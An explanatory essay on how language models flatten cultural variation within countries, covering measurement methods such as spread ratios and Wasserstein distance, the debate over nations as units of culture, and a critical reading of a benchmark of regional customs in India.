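# How language models flatten the diversity within countries

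## What it means to flatten a country, and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to requests. People ask them what other people eat, celebrate and believe, and some researchers use them in place of survey respondents. A model flattens a country when it portrays a varied population as if its members shared one view or practice, leaving out differences between regions, religions, castes, classes and generations.

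Pew Research Center's *Religion and food* (2021), part of a large survey of religion in India, reports that 39% of Indian adults say they are vegetarian. Among Hindus, the share is 71% in the North, 61% in the Central region and 57% in the West, but only 30% in the South, 19% in the Northeast and 18% in the East. Differences between religions are even larger: 92% of Jains say they are vegetarian, compared with 59% of Sikhs, 25% of Buddhists, 10% of Christians and 8% of Muslims. The share among Hindus also varies by caste, from 40% of those in Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and other lower castes to 53% of the rest.

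A statement can be correct about India as a whole and still flatten the differences within it. Suppose someone asks a model whether Indians are vegetarian. Most are not, so "yes" would be wrong, though it fits northern Hindus. But "no" leaves out nearly every Jain and most Hindus in three regions. A more careful answer would be that Indians tend to limit meat in some way, which is true of 81% of adults but doesn't show who limits what.

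In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that the value of variation depends on the task: answers about the capital of France should all agree, while answers meant to represent a population should vary as the population does. A researcher therefore needs to know how much people in a country differ before calling a model's answers flattened.

### Four failures

Studies of flattening cover four different things that often go by similar names but each need their own evidence: a default group, erasure, lost spread and unequal resemblance.

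A default group is the region or community whose practices a model presents when the request names only the country. To find one, a researcher has to know each region's answers beforehand, leave the region out of the prompt, and calculate how often each region's answer would be chosen by chance. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More et al., 2026) did this for five regions of India. One of its questions asks for the most common gift to new parents and offers jewellery, bangles, clothes or sweets, each of which is the usual answer somewhere in India. Chance would give each region about 20% of the choices, and all eight models chose Central and North Indian answers more often than that. This baseline gives regions equal shares whatever their populations, so a model that chose answers in proportion to population would also depart from it.

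Erasure is the absence or near absence of a group from a model's output about a society to which the group belongs. It is hard to show because any text leaves out almost everything. So Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, ask anyone who alleges erasure to specify who is missing, from which output, what knowledge that output should reflect, what a better output would look like, and which unjust or unwanted pattern the omission repeats. For example, a summary that omits people's nationalities has not erased anything if the original document never gave them.

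Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, looked for erasure by counting the places mentioned in 280 replies to requests such as which city an art lover should visit. London accounted for every mention of Northern Europe and Paris for 94% of those of Western Europe, though each city holds less than a tenth of its region's people. No city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa was mentioned. Population is only a rough standard of comparison, since nobody expects travel recommendations to be proportional to it. Qadri and colleagues also use "erasure" to describe simplification, where a place is mentioned but shown in only one way, which a count of mentions would miss. Southern Asia, for example, came up mainly for people interested in spirituality.

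Lost spread means that a model's answers, given on behalf of many people, vary less than those people's own answers. If 1,000 Indian adults answer the question about vegetarianism, roughly 390 will say yes. A model that answers no for each of 1,000 simulated Indian adults has lost all of the spread. A single reply cannot show this, so measuring lost spread requires comparing a full set of answers from people with a full set from the model.

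A model shows unequal resemblance when the answers it gives without being asked to portray anyone are closer to some groups' answers than to others'. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, with no country or persona in the prompt, and compared the answers with those of about 50,000 respondents. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated Europeans. Some unequal resemblance is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match two groups that disagree. This measure also doesn't show how well the same model would describe a poorer or less educated group if asked to.

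The failures can occur separately. A model might describe Indian food as northern Hindu vegetarian cooking but still mention Muslims, Christians and Jains, so it has a default group without erasing those three. Another might simulate a population with exactly 39% vegetarians but choose them at random, so that Muslims are vegetarian as often as Jains. This simulation would match India's overall spread but badly misrepresent how diet differs by religion.

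### Putting a survey to a model

Most measurements come from survey comparison, in which a researcher gives a model the same multiple-choice questions that a survey gave to people and compares the two distributions of answers. The model's answers depend on how its developers trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and preferences or rewards. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine early models with 60 groups of Americans. The base models' answers came closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while those of OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people.

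Researchers commonly get a distribution of answers from a model in one of two ways. Santurkar and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigned to each option. Others ask the question many times with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, built personas from the records of real respondents to the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values. One persona is a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who has a traditional outlook and trusts strangers. Because each persona is based on a real person, each simulated answer can be compared with that person's actual answer.

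Details of the set-up can change the result. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviews prompts from 47 papers, finds that they differ in how they assign the role and signal a person's traits, and tests the effect of both. The rule for choosing words also matters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model can either always output its most likely token or draw at random according to the probabilities. If a model puts 60% on one answer and 40% on another, the first rule produces the first answer every time, so the output has no spread even though the probabilities do. Patterns found with multiple-choice questions also may not hold when a model writes freely, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge.

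### The spread ratio and the Wasserstein-1 distance

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's, 0 means that the model gave everyone the same answer, and anything above 1 means that the model's answers vary more than people's. Ziaei calculates the ratio for each question in each country and then averages the results.

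The Wasserstein-1 distance is the share of answers that must be moved, times how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It can be computed by finding the share of people and the share of the model's answers at or below each point on the scale except the last, then adding up the gaps between the two shares. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey options come in an order. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that ignores order would score the two as equally wrong.

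In a hypothetical country, 60% of people answer 1 on a five-point scale and 40% answer 5, so the standard deviation of their answers is 1.96. Four hypothetical models, with no information about the individuals they stand in for, would score as follows.

| What the model does | Exactly right | Spread ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | 60% | 0 | 1.6 |
| Draws from the true shares | 52% | 1 | 0 |
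| Draws with the two shares swapped | 48% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always answers 3 | 0% | 0 | 2.0 |

The model that always answers 1 puts 40% of its answers four steps from where they belong, which gives an average distance of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The model that draws from the true shares is right when it and the person both answer 1 (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both answer 5 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), so its accuracy is 52%. That is lower than the 60% accuracy of the model that always answers 1, even though drawing from the true shares reproduces the country's answers exactly and always answering 1 leaves out two-fifths of the population. The swapped model has a perfect spread ratio although it turns the majority into the minority, so the spread ratio needs to be read together with the distance.

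The same result holds whatever the numbers are. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of people who choose each option, and q₁, q₂ and so on the probabilities with which the model gives it. The model's expected accuracy is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, a weighted average of the people's shares. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so a model can always get the highest expected accuracy by putting all the weight on the modal answer, the most common one. In this example, the model that always answers 1 still scores higher than the faithful one if near misses get partial credit, because it is off by 1.6 steps on average and the faithful one by 1.92.

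Scoring by accuracy therefore rewards flattening, as real data show. Ziaei calculated that always giving each country's most common answer to each question would be right 63.2% of the time, with a spread ratio of 0. The best of the 16 models and variants tested reached 57.9%. The 63.2% figure is slightly inflated because the most common answers come from the same data used for scoring. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models further on World Values Survey answers. The models' scores for agreement with people rose, and they ended up choosing the most common human answer more often than humans, who choose it just under 50% of the time.

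A model can avoid the conflict between accuracy and spread if it is given the trait that divides people. If the 60% all lived in the north of the imaginary country and the 40% all in the south, a model given each person's region could be right every time with a spread ratio of 1. Real divisions are seldom this clean. A model tuned for accuracy and told to answer as a northern Indian Hindu will say "vegetarian" every time and be wrong about the 29% who are not. It then flattens the differences among northerners rather than those across India as a whole.

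Both measures also depend on how much people disagree. Where nearly everyone gives the same answer, the spread ratio can fall close to 0 even though little diversity is lost, and Ziaei treats the loss on one such question as harmless. A flattened model can also score well on the distance measure wherever opinion is concentrated. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question on which 52% of Chinese respondents chose the lowest point of the scale, which made China easier to match for a model whose own answers cluster together. Distances on scales of different lengths are not directly comparable unless each is divided by the largest possible distance on its scale, as Santurkar and colleagues do.

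### Flattening and the tilt towards the West

Flattening within a country is a fault in how a model's answers vary around its typical answer, or in which of the country's groups they represent. A better-known complaint is that the typical answer itself leans towards the values of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) cites a comparison by Tao and colleagues of five GPT models with values data from 107 countries and territories. The models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

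A model could have a Western tilt without flattening a country, or the reverse. If it gave the average Nigerian view on every question for every Nigerian, it would have no Western tilt but would flatten Nigeria completely. If its simulated Nigerians disagreed with one another as much as real Nigerians do, but around an American average, it would have the tilt without the flattening.

Wang's own experiment comes close to the first case. It used answers from 30 countries in the European Social Survey and personas that at first gave only gender, age and birth year. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the match between simulated and real individuals stayed negligible. Studies that compare only national averages cannot detect this failure to tell one citizen from another. They also assume that the nation is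 the right unit of culture, which scholars of values dispute.

The two faults may still occur together. In Ziaei's most accurate model, the spread ratio was 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria. But models flatten Western populations too. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an early post-trained OpenAI model, leaned towards the views of American liberals and assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. On a test that compared only the most common answers, it would have looked like an excellent match for Democrats, even though it left out their disagreements.

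## Whether a country is a fair unit of culture

A single typical answer leaves out less about a country when its people are more alike. If nearly all Nigerians held one set of values and nearly all Britons another, a model could describe each country with one answer and lose very little. Scholars of values have argued for decades over how close real countries come to this, usually in terms of shares of variance. Researchers can split variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, into a part that comes from differences between national averages and a part that comes from differences among people in the same country.

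### How much of the variation lies between countries

*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found that values vary far more within countries than between them, and that countries agree more than they disagree about which values matter most. It used three datasets that measured values in different ways: one from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, one from representative samples of 19 European countries (42,359 people), and one from the World Values Survey (84,887 people in 62 countries). People nearly everywhere rated autonomy, competence and close relations with others highly. If a nation has a culture of its own, there should be values on which its people agree with one another and differ from foreigners, but conformity was the only good candidate. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two ways the result could be an artefact: people may rate themselves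 against their compatriots rather than against the world, and nations may use rating scales differently.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that measured values using the approach of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Hofstede's 1980 book scored countries on individualism, acceptance of unequal power, unease with uncertainty, and a preference for competition over care. Differences between countries accounted for only about 16–21% of the variance, depending on the dimension, and the rest lay within countries. Occupation sometimes accounted for more, including about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power, even though it was divided into just seven categories, such as workers, top managers and students. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai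 than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They think country may be a better guide to language, traditions and tastes in food (though not, on Pew's figures, to Indian diets).

Each data point in this analysis is the average of a whole sample, so the 16–21% is a share of the variance among sample averages, not among individuals. Averaging cancels much of what makes individuals differ, so the share among individuals should be smaller, and older figures suggest that it is. Hofstede estimated that nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variance in survey answers. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) cites a review of research on individualism that put the figure at 1.2%. On the other hand, Taras and colleagues merged some countries for which they had too little data, such as the Arab states, and so counted differences between those countries as differences within one.

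Measurement error affects all of these estimates. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer differently on another day, and the calculation counts the resulting variation as differences between people in the same country. Wilms, Lanwehr and Kastenmüller (2020) proved mathematically in *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability?* that such error inflates the within-group part of the variation, so the true between-country shares are probably somewhat larger than the published ones.

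How much country matters also depends on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) compared 243 variables from the World Values Survey. Country accounted for 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26% in answers about religion, but only 9% in views of science and technology. It accounted for hardly any of the variance in how important people think family is. Country did not account for more than half of the variance on any question.

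### How a small share can go with a clear difference

Suppose that people in two equally large countries rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 100. The average is 45 in one country and 55 in the other, and the standard deviation within each is 15. Each average is 5 points from the overall mean of 50, so the variance between countries is 5² = 25. The variance within them is 15² = 225. Differences between the countries therefore account for 25 / (25 + 225), or 10%, of the total variance.

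If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring country will outscore a random person from the other about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guessing the overall average for everyone gives a typical error of 15.8 points, and guessing the average for each person's country reduces that to 15.

But the difference between the averages is beyond doubt. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the standard error of each average (how far it would typically shift if researchers repeated the survey with new people) is 15/√1,000, or about 0.5 points. The standard error of the 10-point gap is about 0.7 points. Countries can therefore keep much the same order from one survey to the next, even though nationality is a poor guide to any one citizen.

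People can agree on the data and still disagree about whether a country is a fair unit of culture. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two research traditions. The first studies how culture shapes individual minds, and the second, which Hofstede pioneered, compares societies. A share of 10% is discouraging for the first tradition but no obstacle to the second.

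### The case for nations

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, argue that culture is collective by definition, so it is a mistake to look for it in differences between individuals. They liken a national culture to a gravitational field that draws citizens towards a centre without holding them all at one point. When they averaged people's values in the World Values Survey by town and by sub-national region, differences between nations accounted for most of the variation. When they plotted groups from five large countries, the groups clustered by nation. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and other social categories explained almost nothing beyond what nationality did. Palikot and colleagues cite this paper, along with an older one, for the view that culture explains up to 36% of the variance in some aspects of life, far above Hofstede's 4.2%.

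Suppose each town in the two imaginary countries has 25 respondents, and we replace them with their average. If towns in the same country don't really differ, chance alone gives the town averages a variance of 225/25 = 9, and country's share of the variance rises from 10% to 25/(25 + 9), or 74%. The share rises even though nobody has changed their mind, because disagreements within each town cancel out in the average.

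Now suppose that 25 of the 225 comes from differences between towns. The town averages then have a variance of 25 + 200/25 = 33 within each country, and country's share is only 43%. A high share after averaging is therefore evidence that places within a country differ less than countries do, but not that the people in any one place agree.

Akaliyski and colleagues describe the differences that averaging removes as random noise and arbitrary variation. That is reasonable when comparing nations, but anyone asking a model about Indian food would want to know that nearly all Jains and few Muslims are vegetarian. The finding that religion adds little to what nationality explains doesn't rule out such divides, because a category that explains little worldwide can still explain a great deal in one country or on one topic.

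The result is hard to reconcile with that of Taras and colleagues, who found that several other categories predicted values better than country did. They tested each category alone and then many together, and in the joint test country was only a marginal predictor. But some of the better predictors, such as economic freedom and corruption, are measured for whole countries. In a joint test they can account for differences that nationality would otherwise explain, so their better performance is weak evidence against using nations as units of culture.

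Schools, laws and media often differ from one country to the next, so people in the same country have experiences in common, which supports treating it as a unit of culture. But Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience, and Taras and colleagues note that tribal histories there often matter more than national institutions. They also report the argument that migration and global media now blur national differences. According to Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, Jackson and Medvedev analysed the values of over 400,000 people in 76 countries and found that since 1981 rich Western countries had become more distinct from the rest of the world, while countries in the same region had become more alike.

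Dividing a country into regions may not help much either. Taras and colleagues point out that smaller areas are more uniform internally but also more similar to one another, so regional averages can have the same weakness as national ones.

### Benchmarks that treat nationality as culture

People who build tests of models' cultural knowledge often take the nation for granted. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 culture benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring models) from an anthropological point of view and identified six recurring faults. One is the use of the nation-state as a proxy for culture, which they find in six benchmarks:

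- SeaExam and CulturalAtlas assign norms to countries in statements such as "In Chinese culture...". SeaExam also puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.
- LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as the sign of a "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.
- BLEnD, CDEval and X-FACTR sort people into national groups, which hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. AlKhamissi and colleagues give BLEnD some credit for making comparisons within countries as well.

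AlKhamissi and colleagues object to treating countries as units of culture, partly on the basis of work by the anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson, who argue that nation-states are political constructions and not natural cultural units. Colonial history and movement across borders have shaped these states, and people within them still disagree about what their customs mean. AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise several benchmarks for treating the majority's answer as the correct one. A benchmark that did this for whole nations would reward flattening, as scoring by accuracy does, because a model would lose marks for giving a minority's answer even if that answer was usual in the minority's own community.

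The count of six benchmarks depends on judgement. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and prioritised close reading over statistical coverage. For example, they do not list this fault for NormAd, although it covers etiquette in 75 countries.

Benchmark builders have a practical reason to compare countries. The larger national surveys put the same questions to people in dozens of countries, and international bodies publish figures for the same units, such as income and schooling. Taras and colleagues quote Hofstede's view that nations "are usually the only kind of units available for comparison". National surveys include few respondents from smaller groups. In a sample of 1,000, a religious minority with 2% of the population supplies about 20 people, and if half of them say yes to a question, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. A test with national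 data can at least detect a model that gives American answers for every country, which a test with no cultural data would miss.

AlKhamissi and colleagues accept part of this. They would keep the nation as one layer among several, alongside local, transnational and diaspora communities. That seems right for benchmarks too. The lack of data on smaller groups is a good reason to start with countries, but a high score on national questions doesn't show that a model knows anything about those groups.

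### Models also shrink the differences between countries

Comparing countries has already revealed a fault in language models that a study of one country could not. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The respondents had rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, singing and kissing, are in each of 10 situations. For each of the 150 scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate the average rating in a named society, on the survey's scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They then calculated a spread ratio across societies instead of across people, dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates by that of the survey averages.

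| Model | Spread ratio | Spread ratio, corrected for sampling error | Average correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

All four models understated the differences between societies by about half. The correction allows for chance variation in the survey averages, which makes societies look more different than they are. The last column shows how well a model identified which societies are stricter about a given behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 did much better on kissing (0.62) and flirting (0.58) than on reading a newspaper (0.11) or talking (0.07). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, so more of this appears in the models' training text. They call the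 explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

A general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale doesn't explain the shrinkage, because within a single society the models' ratings of different scenarios varied more than the survey's. Ignorance of norms isn't a full explanation either. Eriksson and colleagues cite an American study in which models estimated everyday norms better than most human participants did. A model can apparently estimate one country's norms well and still underestimate how far other countries differ from them.

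Prompts in the language of the local survey helped somewhat. In a test with 16 societies, they removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model. But in a smaller test, the extra variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia can be compared directly because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

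Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the ones the same model gave for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. They were not especially close to the ratings of actual Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. The models' default ratings therefore reflected their own picture of the United States more than actual American opinion.

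The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. But averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all respondents, and asking GPT-5 about university students barely improved its match with the survey. Three values from the same survey correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with results from representative samples. The sampling could still explain some of the weak correlations, but it is unlikely to explain why the differences were half the size they should be.

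Shrinkage between countries can hide shrinkage within them. If a model halved both the gap between the two imaginary countries' averages and the spread around each average, 10% of the variance would still lie between countries, so checking that share would not reveal the loss. If the model kept the 10-point gap and halved only the spread within each country, the share would rise to 31%, and two largely overlapping populations would look like distinct national types.

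### When a national average is good enough

A national average is adequate for questions about the nation. Someone who compares how religious two countries are, or relates values to national income, needs the averages and can rely on them if the samples are good. An average is also adequate where people mostly agree. Fischer and Schwartz found wide consensus that autonomy matters, so a model will seldom mislead users by saying that people in a given country value it.

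The same average is a poor guide to a person, so a manager who looks up a country's individualism score before meeting a new colleague learns little about that colleague. In the imaginary countries, knowing someone's nationality reduced the typical error in guessing about them by only about 5%. An average may even describe nobody. If 60% of people answer 1 and 40% answer 5, the average is 2.6.

Treating a country as one culture does the most harm when disagreement follows social divisions, because the same people then get the wrong answer every time. In India, answers to many everyday questions differ by region. Among Europeans, even within one country, education and income affect how closely people's answers resemble those of models. The national average doesn't show whether such divisions exist, so a model needs figures for each group as well.

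## India's regions in everyday questions

Large surveys mostly ask about values and opinions rather than everyday customs, such as what people give new parents or wear to a wedding. Madhusudan and colleagues asked people in five regions of India the same questions about such customs. They then tested how models answer when a question names one of those regions and when it names only India.

Their benchmark, Indica, followed an earlier one that also looked below the national level. *SANSKRITI* (2025) covers all 28 Indian states and 8 union territories, on subjects such as cuisine, costume and festivals, and compares models' performance from state to state. Madhusudan and colleagues class it as a test of factual knowledge. For Indica, people in every region answered the same questions about daily life, so researchers can compare one region's customs directly with another's.

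### Building the benchmark

The subjects come from the Outline of Cultural Materials, a scheme with more than 700 subcategories that anthropologists use to organise descriptions of cultures. Madhusudan and colleagues picked 18 subcategories in eight domains, including food, education, finance and traffic. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to suggest topics and then draft questions modelled on examples the researchers had written. They chose 39 of the topics and removed ambiguous or repetitive questions, which left 611.

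They recruited five people from each region (North, South, East, West and Central) through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Everyone had lived in their region for most of their life. All 25 answered all 611 questions in their own words in October and November 2025. The questions were spread over 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, so each participant spent roughly 14 to 46 hours in total.

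A region received an answer to a question only if at least four of its five participants agreed. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, made a first judgement, and two of the researchers checked every case. On 96 questions no region reached four, so the researchers dropped them. The other 515 questions have 1,630 regional answers between them, or about three each. Some examples:

| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
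|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift to new parents | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| Auspicious fabrics for celebrations | Silk | Silk and cotton | No agreed answer | Silk | Silk |
| When discounts are most common | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Are tinted car windows allowed? | No | No | No | No | No |

A model that named the festival of Diwali as India's shopping season would be right for three regions. Its answer would be incomplete for the South, where people also shop for Pongal, and wrong for the East, where the shopping season is Durga Puja.

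### How far the regions agree

All five regions had a valid answer to 132 questions, and on 52 of these (39.4%) all five answers were the same. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mainly regional, not national.

Agreement was highest on traffic and transport, where all five regions gave the same answer to 12 of 53 questions (22.6%), and lowest on festivals and rituals, where they did so on 2 of 109 (1.8%). Agreement on food was also low, at 6.0%, and education reached only 13.8% despite national curricula. These percentages count every question in the domain, including those for which some region had no valid answer, so the comparable overall figure is 10.1% (52 of 515), not 39.4%. On festivals, participants from different regions often named different activities, not just different words for the same one. Asked about games at the harvest festival,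 southern participants named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, while those from Central India named kite flying.

"Regional, not national" is a questionable summary of these results, though, because at least one region had no agreed answer to 479 of the original 611 questions. Another 80 questions had a clear answer in every region, but not the same one, and 52 had one answer across India. Disagreement within regions is as much a problem for regional averages as for national ones.

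Full agreement is also a demanding standard, because one region with a different answer is enough to rule it out. Any two regions agreed on most of the questions that both had answers to, from 60.1% for South and East to 68.3% for North and Central.

The researchers also defined agreement strictly, treating "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. GPT-4o had looser instructions, which let regions match if any part of their answers did. Among 106 questions with answers from every region, GPT-4o found full agreement on 75, which the researchers cut to 49. The published labels also contain some mistakes. For example, all five regions answered that elders get food first, but the question is labeled as lacking full agreement.

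With only five people per region, the strict definition can make chance variation look like a regional difference. If 80% of people in every region would mention cotton as well as silk, the probability that at least four of a region's five participants mention it, making it part of that region's answer, is 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 74%. All five regions would then match only about 22% of the time, even though their people were exactly alike. Chance can't explain answers as different as jallikattu and kite flying, but 39.4% probably underestimates how often India's regions agree.

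### When the question names the region

For the first model test, Madhusudan and colleagues added the region to each question ("In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?"). Eight models, most released in 2025, answered each of the 1,630 resulting questions 30 times, in one sentence each time. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model and one of the eight, marked the answers. It gave full marks to an answer that described the same practice as the region's answer with no significant additions or omissions, half marks to one that had the right core but something missing or added, and no marks to one that was inconsistent with the region's answer. In a check of 100 answers, its marks agreed with human judgement 80% to 90% of the time.

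The models gave fully correct answers between 13.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 20.9% (Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba) of the time. Most answers, 61% to 75%, were partly correct and earned half marks, which brought every model's overall score to about 50%. Only 11% to 18% were wrong. The overall scores depend heavily on how much a partly correct answer is worth. If it earned 0.3 instead of 0.5, the models would score 36% to 39%. If it earned 0.7, they would score 63% to 67%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seldom wrong but often only partly right, would move from joint fifth place to first.

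Models lost marks mainly by adding too much. Madhusudan and colleagues examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 added material, 1 left something out and 10 did both. One question asked which religious holidays in West India require people to avoid certain colours. Participants answered that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. Claude added the new moon, mourning periods, white at festivals, and Tuesdays and Saturdays. The researchers see this as a sign that models elaborate on a generic template of Indian culture because they lack knowledge of the region.

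That may be right for the answer about colours, but the marking scheme penalises additions even when they are true. In another example, the participants had agreed that students stay in one classroom while teachers move around. A model gave the same answer but lost half a mark for adding that some secondary schools have students move for specialised subjects. The addition described variation within the region, so here the marking rewards flattening. The 13% to 21% range therefore shows how rarely models give the regional answer without adding anything, and is not a good estimate of how much they know.

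The share of fully correct answers also differed by only 3 to 5 percentage points between regions. Madhusudan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have only superficial knowledge of every region. The scores could also be similar because models give much the same answer whichever region the question names. Any two regions agree on more than 60% of comparable questions, so a generic Indian answer would earn substantial credit in all five. Scoring only the questions on which the regions differ would distinguish regional knowledge from generic answers that happen to be correct.

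### When the question names only India

The second test checked whether the models default to one region. Madhusudan and colleagues took 79 questions on which at least three regions had distinct answers, turned the answers into multiple-choice options, and asked each model to pick the most appropriate one based on "Indian cultural practices". The models did not see which region each option came from. Each model answered every question 30 times with the options shuffled, making about 2,370 choices.

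To see whether a model favoured a region, the researchers compared its choices with random ones. The question about gifts to new parents has four options: jewellery (North), bangles (South), clothes (East and West) and sweets (Central). Random choice would pick each option a quarter of the time, so North, South and Central would each get 25% of the credit, and East and West would get 12.5% each because they share an option. Over all 79 questions, each region's expected share is roughly 20%. The ratios below divide the credit a region received by the credit it would get from random choice.

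| Region | Share of a model's choices | Ratio to random choice | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% | 1.25–1.46 | 1.37 |
| North | 22.4–26.1% | 1.14–1.32 | 1.21 |
| South | 16.6–19.9% | 0.79–0.95 | 0.88 |
| East | 13.3–18.9% | 0.70–1.00 | 0.82 |
| West | 12.9–17.7% | 0.63–0.86 | 0.73 |

All eight models chose Central and North Indian answers more often than they would have by chance. Madhusudan and colleagues give the excess as 30–40% for the two regions in their abstract, but on average it was 37% for Central India and 21% for the North. The lean in these data is fairly modest, since the models still chose answers from the other three regions about half the time.

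The gifts question shows how the wording of an option can affect the result. Participants from Central India had agreed on both jewellery and sweets, but the Central option listed only sweets. A model that chose jewellery therefore got credit for a northern answer, even though jewellery was equally a Central answer. The format also allowed only a single letter, so a model could not explain that gifts vary by region. The test therefore measures which region a model defaults to when it has to choose.

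### Could something other than a default region explain the lean?

When a question asks about India in general, the answer that fits the most Indians is a reasonable choice, but a baseline of equal shares ignores this. Madhusudan and colleagues list the states in only one region, the South, so their description is not enough to calculate exact population shares. In *ifct2017/regions* (2022), a software package that sorts the states into six regions, Central India consists of Chhattisgarh, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh and Uttaranchal (now Uttarakhand). These four states had about a quarter of India's population in the 2011 census. On this grouping, the models chose Central Indian answers roughly in proportion to the region's population.

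But northern and central India together are still over-represented relative to their population. With Rajasthan counted as northern, the two regions had about 39% of India's people in 2011, which is close to the share random choice would give them. The models gave them 47% to 54%. Moving Uttar Pradesh from one region to the other changes which of them looks over-represented, but not their combined share.

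The models may have favoured Central India's answers because other regions often share them, not because of any preference for the region itself. Central India's answers agree with those of the North on 68.3% of comparable questions and with those of the West on 65.0%. But this does not easily explain why models chose the West's answers least often, since those agree with the North's on 63.7% of questions.

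The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Madhusudan and colleagues used a chi-square test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from the expected ones, and found that chance would produce a departure as large as each model's less than once in 1,000 times. But this treats 30 repeats of the same question as 30 separate pieces of evidence. If a model gave the same answer every time, the repeats would add nothing, and the chi-square values (80.7 to 209.5) would have to be divided by 30, leaving them between 2.7 and 7.0. All are below the 9.5 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

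The models' answers presumably varied somewhat between runs, so the right correction is smaller than that. All eight models leaned the same way, which is some reassurance, but they answered the same 79 questions and probably learned from much of the same text. It is uncertain whether the pattern would hold with a different set of questions.

The same five of the 25 participants answered every question for a region, so one person with unusual habits could affect hundreds of regional answers. East India had an agreed answer on only 276 of the 515 questions, compared with 354 in the West. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East is more diverse, but one atypical participant could also have lowered the number. They acknowledge that recruiting through Prolific may have favoured English-speaking people with good internet access, and that rural customs may differ. If the five participants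 from Central India happened to give answers that are common online, models would seem to favour the region when they were really favouring those common answers.

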